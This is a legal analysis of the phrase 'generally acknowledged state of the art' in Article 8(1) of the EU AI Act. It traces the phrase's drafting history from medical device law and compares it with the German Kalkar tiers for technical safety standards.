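# "Generally acknowledged state of the art" in the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

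## The rule in the Act and the three tiers of German law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed product rules cover high-risk AI systems. Some of these belong to products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes that the legislature considered sensitive, such as hiring or border control. The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must ensure that the system meets requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. Under Article 8(1), these requirements must be applied taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase the Act does not define.

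The phrase is undefined, and also odd to a German lawyer. German law has three established formulas for how advanced a technical safeguard must be, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in 1978 in a dispute over a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The German version of Article 8(1) matches none of them exactly, because it combines the adjective from the least demanding formula with the noun from the middle one. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether a provider must do what most of the industry does or what the best available technique allows.

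### Article 8(1) and the requirements it governs

The English text on the European Commission's *Article 8* page requires high-risk AI systems to comply with the requirements of their section of the Act, "taking into account their intended purpose" and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as specified in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Providers must also take their own risk management system into account when ensuring compliance.

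Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements, which cover risk management, training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, instructions for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 8(1) affects how much each of these requires rather than adding another requirement. Many of them use words that set no specific level: data must be "sufficiently" representative and accuracy "appropriate". To work out how much is enough, a provider has to consider the two factors in Article 8(1). On its face, "taking into account" obliges a provider to weigh the state of the art, which is less than a duty to match it in every detail.

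The phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" appears in neither Article 9 nor Article 15 as adopted. Three of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own, connect it to the requirements. Recital 64 applies the full phrase to the measures that providers take to comply with the requirements in general. Under recital 65, on risk management, providers should choose the most appropriate measures in light of the "state of the art in AI", without the words "generally acknowledged". Recital 74 uses the full phrase for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the system should perform "in accordance with" it, which is a firmer link than "taking into account". The shorter wording in recital 65 could be used to argue that Article 9 demands more advanced methods than Article 15, but the argument would be weak because nothing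 in the articles themselves supports the difference.

The European Commission's plain-language summary above the article paraphrases "generally acknowledged state of the art" as "the latest developments in AI technology". But practitioners have often not yet generally acknowledged the latest developments in their field. The Commission notes beside the summary that it is not legally binding, but the paraphrase shows how easily a reader can confuse the two meanings.

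Article 9 imposes much of the Act's practical burden. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the German text of the Act as adopted, a provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found by monitoring after release, and takes targeted measures. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for those it cannot eliminate, then informs and, where appropriate, trains the users. The risk that remains must be acceptable for each hazard and for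 the system as a whole. Before release, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and those that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later operation. The cybersecurity rules list attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err). A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security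 of digital products, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under that law covers what Article 15 requires.

The meaning of "technically feasible", "as resilient as possible" and "appropriate" depends on whose practice or knowledge is used as the standard. For example, a few research groups may have a defence against adversarial examples that no commercial product uses. The choice of standard determines whether that defence counts as feasible and whether a system without it has an appropriate level of robustness.

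### When the requirements apply

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The legislature explained that technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, which together threatened to raise the cost of compliance.

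If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of that type and model without meeting the new requirements. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly after that date.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 8(1). The European Commission labels new and amended passages in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and Article 8(1) has no such label.

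### The Kalkar decision

On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A fast breeder produces more fissile material, chiefly plutonium, than it consumes, which made it more alarming to live near than an ordinary power station. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant had taken every precaution against damage that was necessary according to the state of science and technology.

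The farmer lost in the local administrative court and appealed. In August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster concluded that section 7 was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of that ruling, lists the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law as the grounds. The judges thought parliament could not leave a technology with such consequences to a general clause and a licensing office. They referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

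The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 8 August 1978 in *Kalkar Case 1* (2 BvL 8/77, BVerfGE 49, 89). It agreed that parliament must take the fundamental decisions itself, and that whether to permit nuclear energy was one of them. But it held that parliament had already taken that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, and that the decision included fast breeders. The Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. If new dangers became probable before then, the legislature would have to act again.

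The remaining complaint, about vagueness, is the part of the case that matters for the AI Act. Section 7 contained no figures and no list of safety devices. The judges acknowledged that a legislature that uses undefined terms leaves it to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts to define them, which then have to make up a "regulatory deficit" left by parliament.

The judges nevertheless allowed the open clause. How precise a law must be depends on its subject, and knowledge about technical safety keeps changing. A fixed rule, even if one could be written, would tie protection to what engineers knew when parliament passed it. "Setting up rigid rules would be regression at the expense of safety", the judges wrote (in Donald Kommers's translation), whereas an open clause gave citizens a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They also thought the executive was better equipped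 than parliament to assess risks and adjust safeguards as circumstances changed. They accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternative was unworkable regulation or none. The statute also did not have to promise absolute safety. It allowed a licence even though nobody could rule out future damage with certainty, provided the accepted probability of an accident was as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the possible harm.

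### The three tiers

In making this argument, the judges described three formulas that a legislature can use to tie the law to technical progress. Each is harder to comply with than the one before, and harder for the authority to check.

The *generally accepted rules of technology* (allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik, tier 1) are the rules that most practitioners accept and have proved in use. The German Criminal Code of 1871 already punished builders who endangered others by breaking the generally accepted rules of their craft. In effect, the profession sets the standard through its beliefs and practice, so an authority need only find out "the majority opinion among practicing technicians" by asking them or reading their published rules. As the Federal Constitutional Court pointed out, this standard is slow to change, because a better method doesn't count until most of the trade has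 adopted it.

The *state of the art* (Stand der Technik, tier 2) removes that delay. It covers advanced methods that are technically available, whether or not most practitioners have adopted them, so it advances about as fast as engineering does. General recognition and proof in practice are not decisive. As a result, the authority can no longer settle a question by establishing what most practitioners think. If engineers disagree about whether a new safeguard works or is necessary, the authority has to examine the dispute and reach its own view, and a court may later have to do the same.

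Later German usage sometimes brings back a degree of practical proof for tier 2, though not majority acceptance. In workplace safety, the Universität Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit* describes tier 2 as an advanced stage of development that someone has tried successfully in practice. It treats this tier as a relative level of protection, found by comparing the solutions that businesses already use. One firm with a working solution can therefore raise the level expected of the others.

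The Atomic Energy Act uses the *state of science and technology* (Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik, tier 3). This standard requires the precautions that the newest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, even if nobody can yet build them, in which case the authority must refuse the licence. The standard changes as research advances, and an authority applying it has to establish what scientists currently know and what they still dispute. German courts have been wary of making that assessment themselves. In its Wyhl judgment of 19 December 1985, on another nuclear power station, the Federal Administrative Court relied on Kalkar in holding that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a claimant's brief in litigation over the Biblis nuclear plant, quotes a later ruling that repeats the point.

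The three tiers can require very different levels of protection for the same AI system. Suppose the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants is deciding how to protect it against adversarial examples. Under tier 1, the provider would install the defences that most developers of such tools use, and if most use hardly any, it would have little to do. Under tier 2, it would have to consider a stronger defence that only a few firms had got working, if it could build that defence into its own tool. Under tier 3, it would have to provide whatever protection current research showed to be necessary, and if no one yet knew how to do that, it would have to keep the tool off the market.

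### The German wording of Article 8(1)

The German version of Article 8(1) requires account to be taken of the "allgemein anerkannten Stand der Technik". This phrase combines "allgemein anerkannt" (generally accepted), which marks tier 1, with "Stand der Technik", the name of tier 2. It does not include "Wissenschaft" (science), the word that distinguishes tier 3.

"Generally acknowledged state of the art" comes close to a contradiction in light of Kalkar, where the judges presented the state of the art as a way round the slowness of general acceptance. Article 8(1) brings general acceptance back as a qualifier. If "generally acknowledged" has its usual meaning, most of the field must accept a method before it counts, and the standard drops towards tier 1. If "state of the art" keeps its usual meaning instead, "generally acknowledged" adds very little. A German drafter would have written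 "Regeln der Technik" for tier 1 and left out "allgemein anerkannt" for tier 2.

EU translators do not always use the longer phrase for "state of the art". Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, uses "Stand der Technik", with no adjective, as the standard for a provider's safeguards. This does not prove that anyone chose the longer phrase with the German tiers in mind. The English phrase has its own history in EU medical device law, and the German text is only one of 24 equally authentic language versions of the Act. Lawyers dispute how much Kalkar can contribute to the reading of an EU regulation.

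## How the phrase entered the Act

### Medical device law

EU product-safety law used the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" for decades before the AI Act was drafted. It appears in Annex I of Directive 93/42/EEC, the 1993 law that set safety requirements for most medical devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers had to choose design and construction solutions that conformed to safety principles, "taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art". They also had to put safer design first, then protective measures, then information for users, the same order of priority that Article 9 of the AI Act now uses. Directive 98/79/EC of 1998, on laboratory tests of blood and other samples, repeated the wording.

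Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced the 1993 directive, uses the phrase in two of the general requirements in its Annex I. Requirement 4 keeps the old rule that a manufacturer's risk control measures must conform to safety principles in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under the broader Requirement 1, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". The phrase therefore affects how safe the whole device must be as well as the choice of individual safeguards.

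Neither law defines the phrase, and the 2017 Regulation doesn't use it consistently. It requires manufacturers to develop medical software "in accordance with the state of the art", without "generally acknowledged", and doesn't explain the difference.

The German text of the 1993 directive already refers to the "allgemein anerkannten Standes der Technik", so the mixture of two Kalkar formulas dates from 1993 or earlier. The translators of the AI Act already had this German equivalent and would not have needed to consider nuclear law.

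### The Commission's proposal of 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 9(3) of the proposal required a provider's risk management measures to take into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art, including as reflected in ...". A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If a system follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing.

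The Commission almost certainly took the phrase from medical device law, though this has to be inferred from the wording. The next paragraph of the proposal required the "residual risk associated with each hazard as well as the overall residual risk" to be acceptable, and Regulation 2017/745 has the same words. The proposal also set the same order of priority for risk control measures. The reference to standards was new, since the medical device laws refer to standards in other provisions but not where they mention the state of the art. The word "including" meant that a provider could not treat the standards as a complete account of the state of the art.

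No other article in the proposal's chapter of high-risk requirements contained the phrase. The Commission already connected it with the subject of Article 15, but only in Recital 49, where it called for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art".

Placing the phrase in Article 9(3) limited its scope. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 9 of the proposal as a backup for risks that would remain even if a provider met all the other requirements. The provider had to find those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. On that reading, the proposal applied the state of the art to these additional measures, while the basic requirements on data, logging or human oversight did not refer to it.

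### The Council's drafts

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, moved the phrase out of Article 9(3). The change appears in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a redraft of Articles 8 to 15. France circulated it on 13 January 2022 while holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency, which writes the compromise drafts. The redraft required high-risk systems to comply with all the requirements of the chapter "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". The Presidency explained that it had moved the reference because it "applies to all the requirements specified in the subsequent Articles 9-15".

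The Council's drafting notes record no other reason for the move, which the Presidency presented as a correction of scope. The Presidency did not discuss how demanding the standard was, and its explanation shortened the phrase to "state of the art". The French version of the note, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), also omits the qualifier there, using "l'état de la technique". The Presidency may simply have been abbreviating. But if it had thought that "generally acknowledged" made the standard much lower, one might expect it to say so in a note extending the phrase to six more articles.

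The January draft kept the link to standards and carried it over into Article 8(1). In the same draft, however, the Presidency deleted the sentence in Article 12 of the proposal that required logging functions to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. It did so "to reflect the fact that standards are not obligatory".

For a few months, the draft Act also used this wording for general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems without one specific purpose. The *French compromise proposal* (2022) contained a new Article 4b on these systems. Their providers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, if the systems might be used as high-risk systems or as components of them. The sentence in Article 4b that set out this duty ended with the same reference to harmonised standards and common specifications.

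The Czech Presidency removed the link to standards in the second half of 2022. In the Council of the EU's fourth compromise text, dated 19 October, the Czech drafters explained that they had deleted the sentence in Article 4b(1) to match "the corresponding change in Article 8(1)". They gave no reason for the change in Article 8(1). The French Presidency's argument about Article 12, that standards are voluntary, would also fit here, but Article 12 had required conformity with standards, while under Article 8(1) providers only had to take them into account.

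The Czech drafters said they had moved the connection between harmonised standards and the state of the art to recital 61, where such standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". They took this approach from an informal Commission paper on common specifications, written during negotiations over the Machinery Regulation. This suggests that they were aligning the Act with other product laws, and there is no sign here of a dispute about what AI providers should have to do.

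The Council of the EU's general approach, its negotiating position for talks with Parliament, confirms both changes. In the text of 25 November 2022, Article 8(1) ends at "the generally acknowledged state of the art", and Article 9(3) no longer mentions the state of the art. Article 9(3) keeps only a duty to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance between them. France had added the words about balance in January because some requirements can conflict, for instance accuracy with robustness. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December, as the Council announced that day.

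### Parliament's amendments and the final text

The European Parliament's amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023, also removed the sentence from Article 9(3) and put the phrase in a new Article 8(1a), so by then both institutions wanted the phrase to cover every high-risk requirement. They still disagreed about standards, as Parliament kept the words "including as reflected in the relevant harmonised standards and common specifications". Parliament also wanted providers to take account of official guidelines on applying the Act.

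Parliament went further in Article 15, which would have required providers to include "state-of-the-art measures" for accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity, "according to the specific market segment or scope of application". This wording was stronger than the Council's in one respect, because providers would have had to implement the measures, whereas under Article 8 they only had to take the state of the art into account. It also left out "generally acknowledged". But the reference to market segments would have let a provider argue that less was expected in its own segment.

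The negotiators of the final Act dropped Parliament's sentence from Article 15 and followed the Council in leaving the standards out of Article 8(1). They also made two changes that neither institution had proposed. They moved the intended purpose, which both institutions had kept in a separate paragraph, into the same sentence as the state of the art, so that a provider considers the two together. They also added the words "on AI and AI-related technologies" to the state of the art, which specifies the field a provider should look at. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, should compare it with the state of the art in AI, and cannot rely only on what is customary in recruitment software. The Act's recitals do not explain either change.

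### What the move changed

The phrase now affects requirements that it did not reach in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Under Article 10, for example, a provider must examine its training data for gaps and for biases likely to harm people. No article in the proposal required the provider to compare its methods for doing this with those of the field, but Article 8(1) now requires it to take the acknowledged methods into account. The same applies to human oversight, where the design of a screen or a stop function can be better or worse by the standards of the time. The effect on technical documentation is probably small, because the Act lists most of what the documents must contain.

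The move to Article 8(1) also widened the phrase's scope within Article 9. The proposal applied it to risk management measures, which come at the end of the process. Article 8(1) covers all of Article 9, so a provider must now also consider the state of the art when it identifies and estimates risks and when it tests the system. For example, if the field has accepted a method of searching for a model's failures before release, a provider can no longer excuse not considering it by arguing that the phrase applies only to the choice of safeguards.

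Removing the link to standards changed less. Schuett noticed the Council's deletion during the negotiations and argued that it would not make standards less important, because they would still offer guidance and carry the presumption of conformity. The final Act supports him, since Article 40 contains the presumption and recital 121 keeps the Council's sentence that harmonised standards normally reflect the state of the art. But an authority arguing from a published standard now has to rely on a recital for the connection, which the proposal had put in the article itself. The word "normally" also leaves room to argue that a particular standard is out of date.

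### Two definitions

The legislature never defined the phrase, but other bodies have. The medical device industry relies on ISO 14971, its international standard on risk management. The 2007 edition explained in its guidance that "state of the art" meant what is currently and generally accepted as good practice. It suggested establishing this from standards for similar devices, best practice in comparable products and accepted scientific research. The 2019 edition moved the explanation into its definitions, as a note to the entry for "state of the art".

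The European Commission defines "state-of-the-art" for AI in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871. In this decision, which replaced a 2023 request, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write the standards for the Act's high-risk requirements. The standards must take into account the "generally acknowledged state-of-the art on AI".

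| | ISO 14971:2019 | European Commission's request |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" | Same words |
| Basis | "relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" | Same words |
| Acceptance | "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine" | "accepted as good practice in technology" |
| What the term does not necessarily imply | "the most technologically advanced solution" | "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage or with insufficient technological maturity" |
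| "Generally acknowledged state of the art" | Another name for the same thing | No statement on whether the two phrases differ |

The identical words in the first two rows come from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a general vocabulary for standards writers, so they do not by themselves show that the Commission worked from ISO 14971. The remaining similarities are stronger evidence that it did. Guide 2 does not mention good practice in its definition and has no sentence about what the state of the art does "not necessarily imply". ISO 14971 has both, and the Commission's text has a version of each.

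The Commission dropped "medicine", "currently" and "generally" from ISO's wording. "Medicine" was irrelevant to a text about AI, and "currently" would have added little because the definition already refers to "a given time". Omitting "generally" could matter more, because the Commission does not say who has to accept a practice or how many of them. A technique that a few respected developers consider good practice might meet the Commission's definition but not ISO's. CEN and Cenelec could argue that the Commission was explaining the phrase "generally acknowledged state-of-the art" and did not need to repeat "generally".

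The two texts differ more clearly in the sentence on what the term does not necessarily imply. Suppose one company has used a method for detecting bias in its products for years, with good results, and its competitors use something simpler. Under ISO 14971, a competitor could say that the method is only the most advanced solution on the market and that the state of the art need not include it. The competitor couldn't use that defence under the Commission's wording, because a method used for years is neither experimental nor immature. It would have to argue that the method is not yet accepted as good practice. Under both texts, though, the most advanced solution, or even very recent research, could sometimes count, because "does not necessarily imply" is not a flat exclusion.

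A note in ISO 14971 also says that people sometimes call the state of the art the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the extra words have no separate effect. The Commission moves from the longer phrase to the shorter one without comment, which suggests that it considered them equivalent, although it does not say so.

Neither definition is part of the Act. ISO 14971 is a private standard for another industry. The Commission's definition has more official weight, and the sentence that introduces it closely follows recital 64 of the Act, so it is good evidence of how the Commission understands the phrase. But the decision instructs CEN and Cenelec about the standards they write. It places no duty on providers, and a court interpreting Article 8(1) could read the phrase differently. The Commission also barred the standards bodies from defining undefined terms "in a way that contradicts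 the legislative intent or objectives" of the Act. As adopted, the decision expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

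## Which tier the Act adopts

Neither the Commission nor the text of the Act settles how widely practitioners must accept a method before it counts. Lawyers can argue that Article 8(1) roughly matches tier 1, that it roughly matches tier 2, or that it contains an EU concept matching neither. All three readings include precautions that nearly every competent developer takes and exclude techniques that have only worked in a laboratory. They differ on methods that work and that a few firms already use, but that most of the field has not adopted.

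### The case for tier 1

Courts usually try to give every word of a law some effect, so they would probably read "generally acknowledged" as adding something to "state of the art". Most naturally, it restricts the standard to advanced methods that the field at large recognises. That is close to the test for tier 1, which is the majority opinion among practitioners.

Fairness to providers also supports this reading. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it should be able to find out beforehand what those duties are. It can learn what the field accepts by reading standards and asking practitioners, but it can't easily learn what one competitor has working in-house, especially in AI, where firms keep many of their training and testing methods secret.

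Caballero Cuevas (2025) comes near this position in *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems*, but does not assign a tier. Writing for a Swiss centre for banking law, he takes the phrase to mean "well-established and recognised best practices" in AI and excludes research that is still experimental or technologically immature. He also calls the standard "the rules of the art", French-speaking lawyers' term for the accepted rules of a trade.

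His commentary is weaker support for tier 1 than it first appears. He takes his definition from a draft of the Commission's standardisation request, which refers to good practice, and "well-established" is his own interpretation. He also wants the requirements to develop with technological advances and to encourage continuous improvement. A standard based on what most of the trade already does would do little to encourage anyone to improve first.

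### The case for tier 2

Supporters of tier 2 can rely on the words "state of the art", but they have to explain what "generally acknowledged" adds. Their best answer is that it excludes immature methods. A technique may be available as published code while specialists still doubt that it works outside its inventors' own test. On this reading, "generally acknowledged" excludes that technique without requiring most firms to have adopted the ones that remain.

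The word "acknowledged" supports this argument, because people can acknowledge that a method works without using it. Suppose independent researchers have confirmed a way of detecting bias in hiring tools and university courses teach it, but only two vendors have built it into their products. Specialists generally acknowledge the method, although the industry has not generally adopted it. Tier 1 in German law requires both acceptance and proof in use, whereas Article 8(1) mentions only acknowledgement.

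The Act's purpose also supports tier 2. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. If majority practice set the standard, providers could keep their duties light by all being slow to adopt better safeguards. The Federal Constitutional Court gave much the same reason in 1978 for a formula more demanding than the accepted rules of technology.

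### Whether the adjective adds anything

Medical device regulators have worked with the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" the longest, and they treat "generally acknowledged" as redundant. *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, collects several explanations of "state of the art". The group consists of representatives of all the member states and is chaired by a Commission official. The explanation from ISO 14971 includes a note that "generally acknowledged state of the art" is just another name for "state of the art". Two of the other explanations, one of them from an international forum of device regulators, repeat this note.

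This weakens the argument that "generally acknowledged" must restrict "state of the art", but it doesn't establish that the Act adopts tier 2. The same three texts also make general acceptance as good practice part of the state of the art, so in device law "generally acknowledged" adds nothing. Proof that the two phrases are synonyms may only show that plain "state of the art" is less demanding in EU product law than its German translation suggests.

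Another quoted text, the older EU guidance on clinical evaluation, is harder to assign to a tier. It counts "benchmark devices" and the medical alternatives available to patients as part of the state of the art. A manufacturer following it has to compare its device with specific good products, as in a tier 2 assessment, as well as with common industry practice. Device practice thus supports a standard based on accepted good practice, but it gives no clear rule on how many manufacturers must already have adopted a solution.

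### Why tier 3 finds little support

The Act's wording hardly supports tier 3. Article 8(1) doesn't mention science, and Article 9 limits design measures to what is "technically feasible", which rules out a duty to take precautions that nobody can yet build.

The rule that residual risk must be acceptable is separate from the tier that Article 8(1) refers to. If no available method reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the provider has to keep the system off the market, as it would under tier 3. But that duty would apply in the same way if Article 8(1) referred to tier 1, so it isn't evidence that the Act adopts tier 3.

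### The wording of other EU laws

If EU legislators chose among these phrases deliberately, a scale should be visible across different laws, and at first sight it is. Article 8(1) of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on the security of personal data, refers to the "state of the art". The Product Liability Directive of 2024 refers to the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". Translated into German, these phrases look much like the three Kalkar tiers.

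The scientific formula sets a higher standard. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect if that state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the directive's 1985 predecessor in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). It held that the test was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the practice or safety standards of the manufacturer's industry. EU legislators therefore had a formula for the most advanced knowledge, and they did not use it in Article 8(1). The comparison has limits, since the liability defence concerns which defects somebody could have discovered, while Article 8(1) concerns which safeguards a provider should build.

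There is much less evidence that legislators intended a difference in strictness between the other two phrases. The GDPR, which uses plain "state of the art", applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. If that phrase set the stricter standard, a shop storing its customers' addresses would face a stricter technical requirement than the maker of a system that screens asylum seekers. The GDPR softens this by listing the costs of implementation and the degree of risk alongside the state of the art. Even so, it would be a strange priority for a legislature to choose deliberately.

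The best support for the idea of a scale is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". "Reflecting" is firmer than "taking into account", and a legislature might expect more from the few companies that build such models than from the maker of a hiring tool. But the separate origins of the two phrases explain the difference in wording at least as well as a deliberate scale does. The legislature added the rules on these models late in the negotiations, whereas the phrase in Article 8(1) comes from medical device law.

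The German wording of the Act is too inconsistent to be read as a scale. Article 10(5), as originally adopted, allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, on condition that they applied "state-of-the-art" security measures. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The German text of the amendment, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the "modernsten" (most modern) measures in that article but uses "Stand der Technik" elsewhere. Taken literally, "most modern" is more demanding than tier 2, and nobody working from the Kalkar tiers would have chosen it as an equivalent.

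### An EU concept

The German tiers would not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what an EU regulation means. Under settled case law, including *Ekro* (1984), a provision of EU law normally has an autonomous and uniform meaning throughout the Union unless it expressly refers to national law. Article 8(1) makes no such reference, so the judges would normally work out its meaning from its wording, context and purpose. The Court also held in *CILFIT* (1982) that a legal term doesn't necessarily have the same meaning in EU law as in national law, and that judges must compare the different language versions.

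The rule matters in practice because a provider that has shown its system to be compliant may sell it in all the member states. If German courts applied the Kalkar tiers and Italian courts applied a different test, the same system could be lawful in Italy but unlawful in Germany. In any case, the Kalkar judges were interpreting a German statute under the German constitution, not EU law.

The Court would look to EU product law for context. In *KI & CE* (2024), Rohrßen argues from the AI Act's structure that it belongs to that body of law. The Act regulates the moment when someone places a system on the market, it has rules on conformity and presumptions of conformity, and its definitions of importer, distributor and other roles parallel those in the EU's general product safety regulation. His article is a general overview and does not set out to interpret Article 8(1). But if he is right,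 decades of use in medical device law are better evidence of what the phrase means than a judgment about a nuclear reactor.

One ruling on product standards gives some idea of how EU judges approach the question. In *Orona* (13 September 2023), as the Medical Device Coordination Group summarises it, the General Court held that a manufacturer may choose a solution equivalent to the one in a harmonised standard. Accepting only identical measures would exclude alternatives however safe they were, and would hold back innovation. Harmonised standards represent the state of the art, but not always, because it depends on their content and clarity. The judges were willing to question a document that the industry had agreed on, which fits tier 2 better than tier 1. However, the case concerned the status of standards, and the summary contains nothing on the words "generally acknowledged".

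The autonomous reading is methodologically the most convincing of the three, and the Court would probably adopt it. A provider can't work out what to do from it alone, because the Court would still have to decide whose acknowledgement counts and whether a method must be widely used to count as acknowledged. The texts from device law and the Commission's definition suggest an answer between tiers 1 and 2, under which a method must be mature and recognised by specialists as good practice, but need not be in use at most firms. A German lawyer can still use Kalkar to describe that position, but not to justify it.

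### "Technically feasible" and "as resilient as possible"

Some requirements have their own wording that raises the standard. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". A safeguard that two competitors have built into similar products is feasible, even if the rest of the industry doesn't use it. Article 9(5) therefore seems to require something like tier 2 for design measures, even if Article 8(1) alone would require only tier 1.

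Supporters of tier 1 can reply that Article 8(1) governs how one reads Article 9, so "feasible" means feasible with methods that the field acknowledges, but that strains the word. The surrounding text gives them a better reply. Article 9(5) is about finding the "most appropriate" measures, and Article 9(4) provides for a balance between the requirements, so a provider may reject a feasible safeguard that would make the system much less accurate. Rejecting a safeguard because of its cost is harder to justify, since Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost, whereas the GDPR's rule on security does. The provider would have to rely on recital 64, under which measures should be proportionate as well as effective.

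Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Read alone, this wording goes further and would oblige a provider to use the best protection in existence. But Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the two provisions are consistent only if "possible" means reasonably possible for a system of that kind. Even on this reading, a provider would have little room to defend a weak system on the ground that competitors' systems are equally weak.

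The stronger wording in Article 15(4) is also limited to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Deliberate attacks fall under Article 15(5), which requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider may thus face a stricter requirement for a faulty sensor than for an attacker who feeds the system manipulated images. The legislature probably didn't intend this, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of either paragraph.

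### How weak "taking into account" is

Under Article 8(1), high-risk systems must *comply* with the requirements, and the provider must *take into account* the state of the art in achieving this. Failing to use an acknowledged method is therefore not a breach in itself, though the provider may be in breach because the system isn't robust enough or its residual risk is too high. Using every acknowledged method is not a complete defence, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

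The Medical Device Coordination Group makes the same distinction for medical devices. It considers "taking into account" different from "compliance", because no law defines the state of the art and the concept has too many changing aspects for a single definition. It concludes that neither the authorities nor the independent bodies that certify devices can invoke the state of the art to force a manufacturer to use a particular standard.

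The group was protecting the rule that technical standards are voluntary. It did not suggest that manufacturers may settle for less safety than the standards provide. A manufacturer that departs from the state of the art as the standards describe it must show that its own solution is adequate, for instance through a more thorough risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between its solution and the standard, and must record this in the technical documentation. The certifying bodies must consider the available standards and guidance even if the manufacturer doesn't claim to follow them. The guidance isn't binding even for medical devices, and it has no authority over the AI Act. Its reasoning still carries over fairly well, because the Act uses the same words and standards under it are also voluntary.

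The Court of Justice has interpreted a similar formula in Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to take the state of the art into account when they choose security measures. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax authority, the Court accepted that an organisation has some discretion in that choice. But it held that national courts must examine whether the measures were in substance appropriate to the risks, and that the organisation bears the burden of proving that they were. If the Court treated Article 8(1) in the same way, a provider could not comply merely by recording that it had considered the state of the art.

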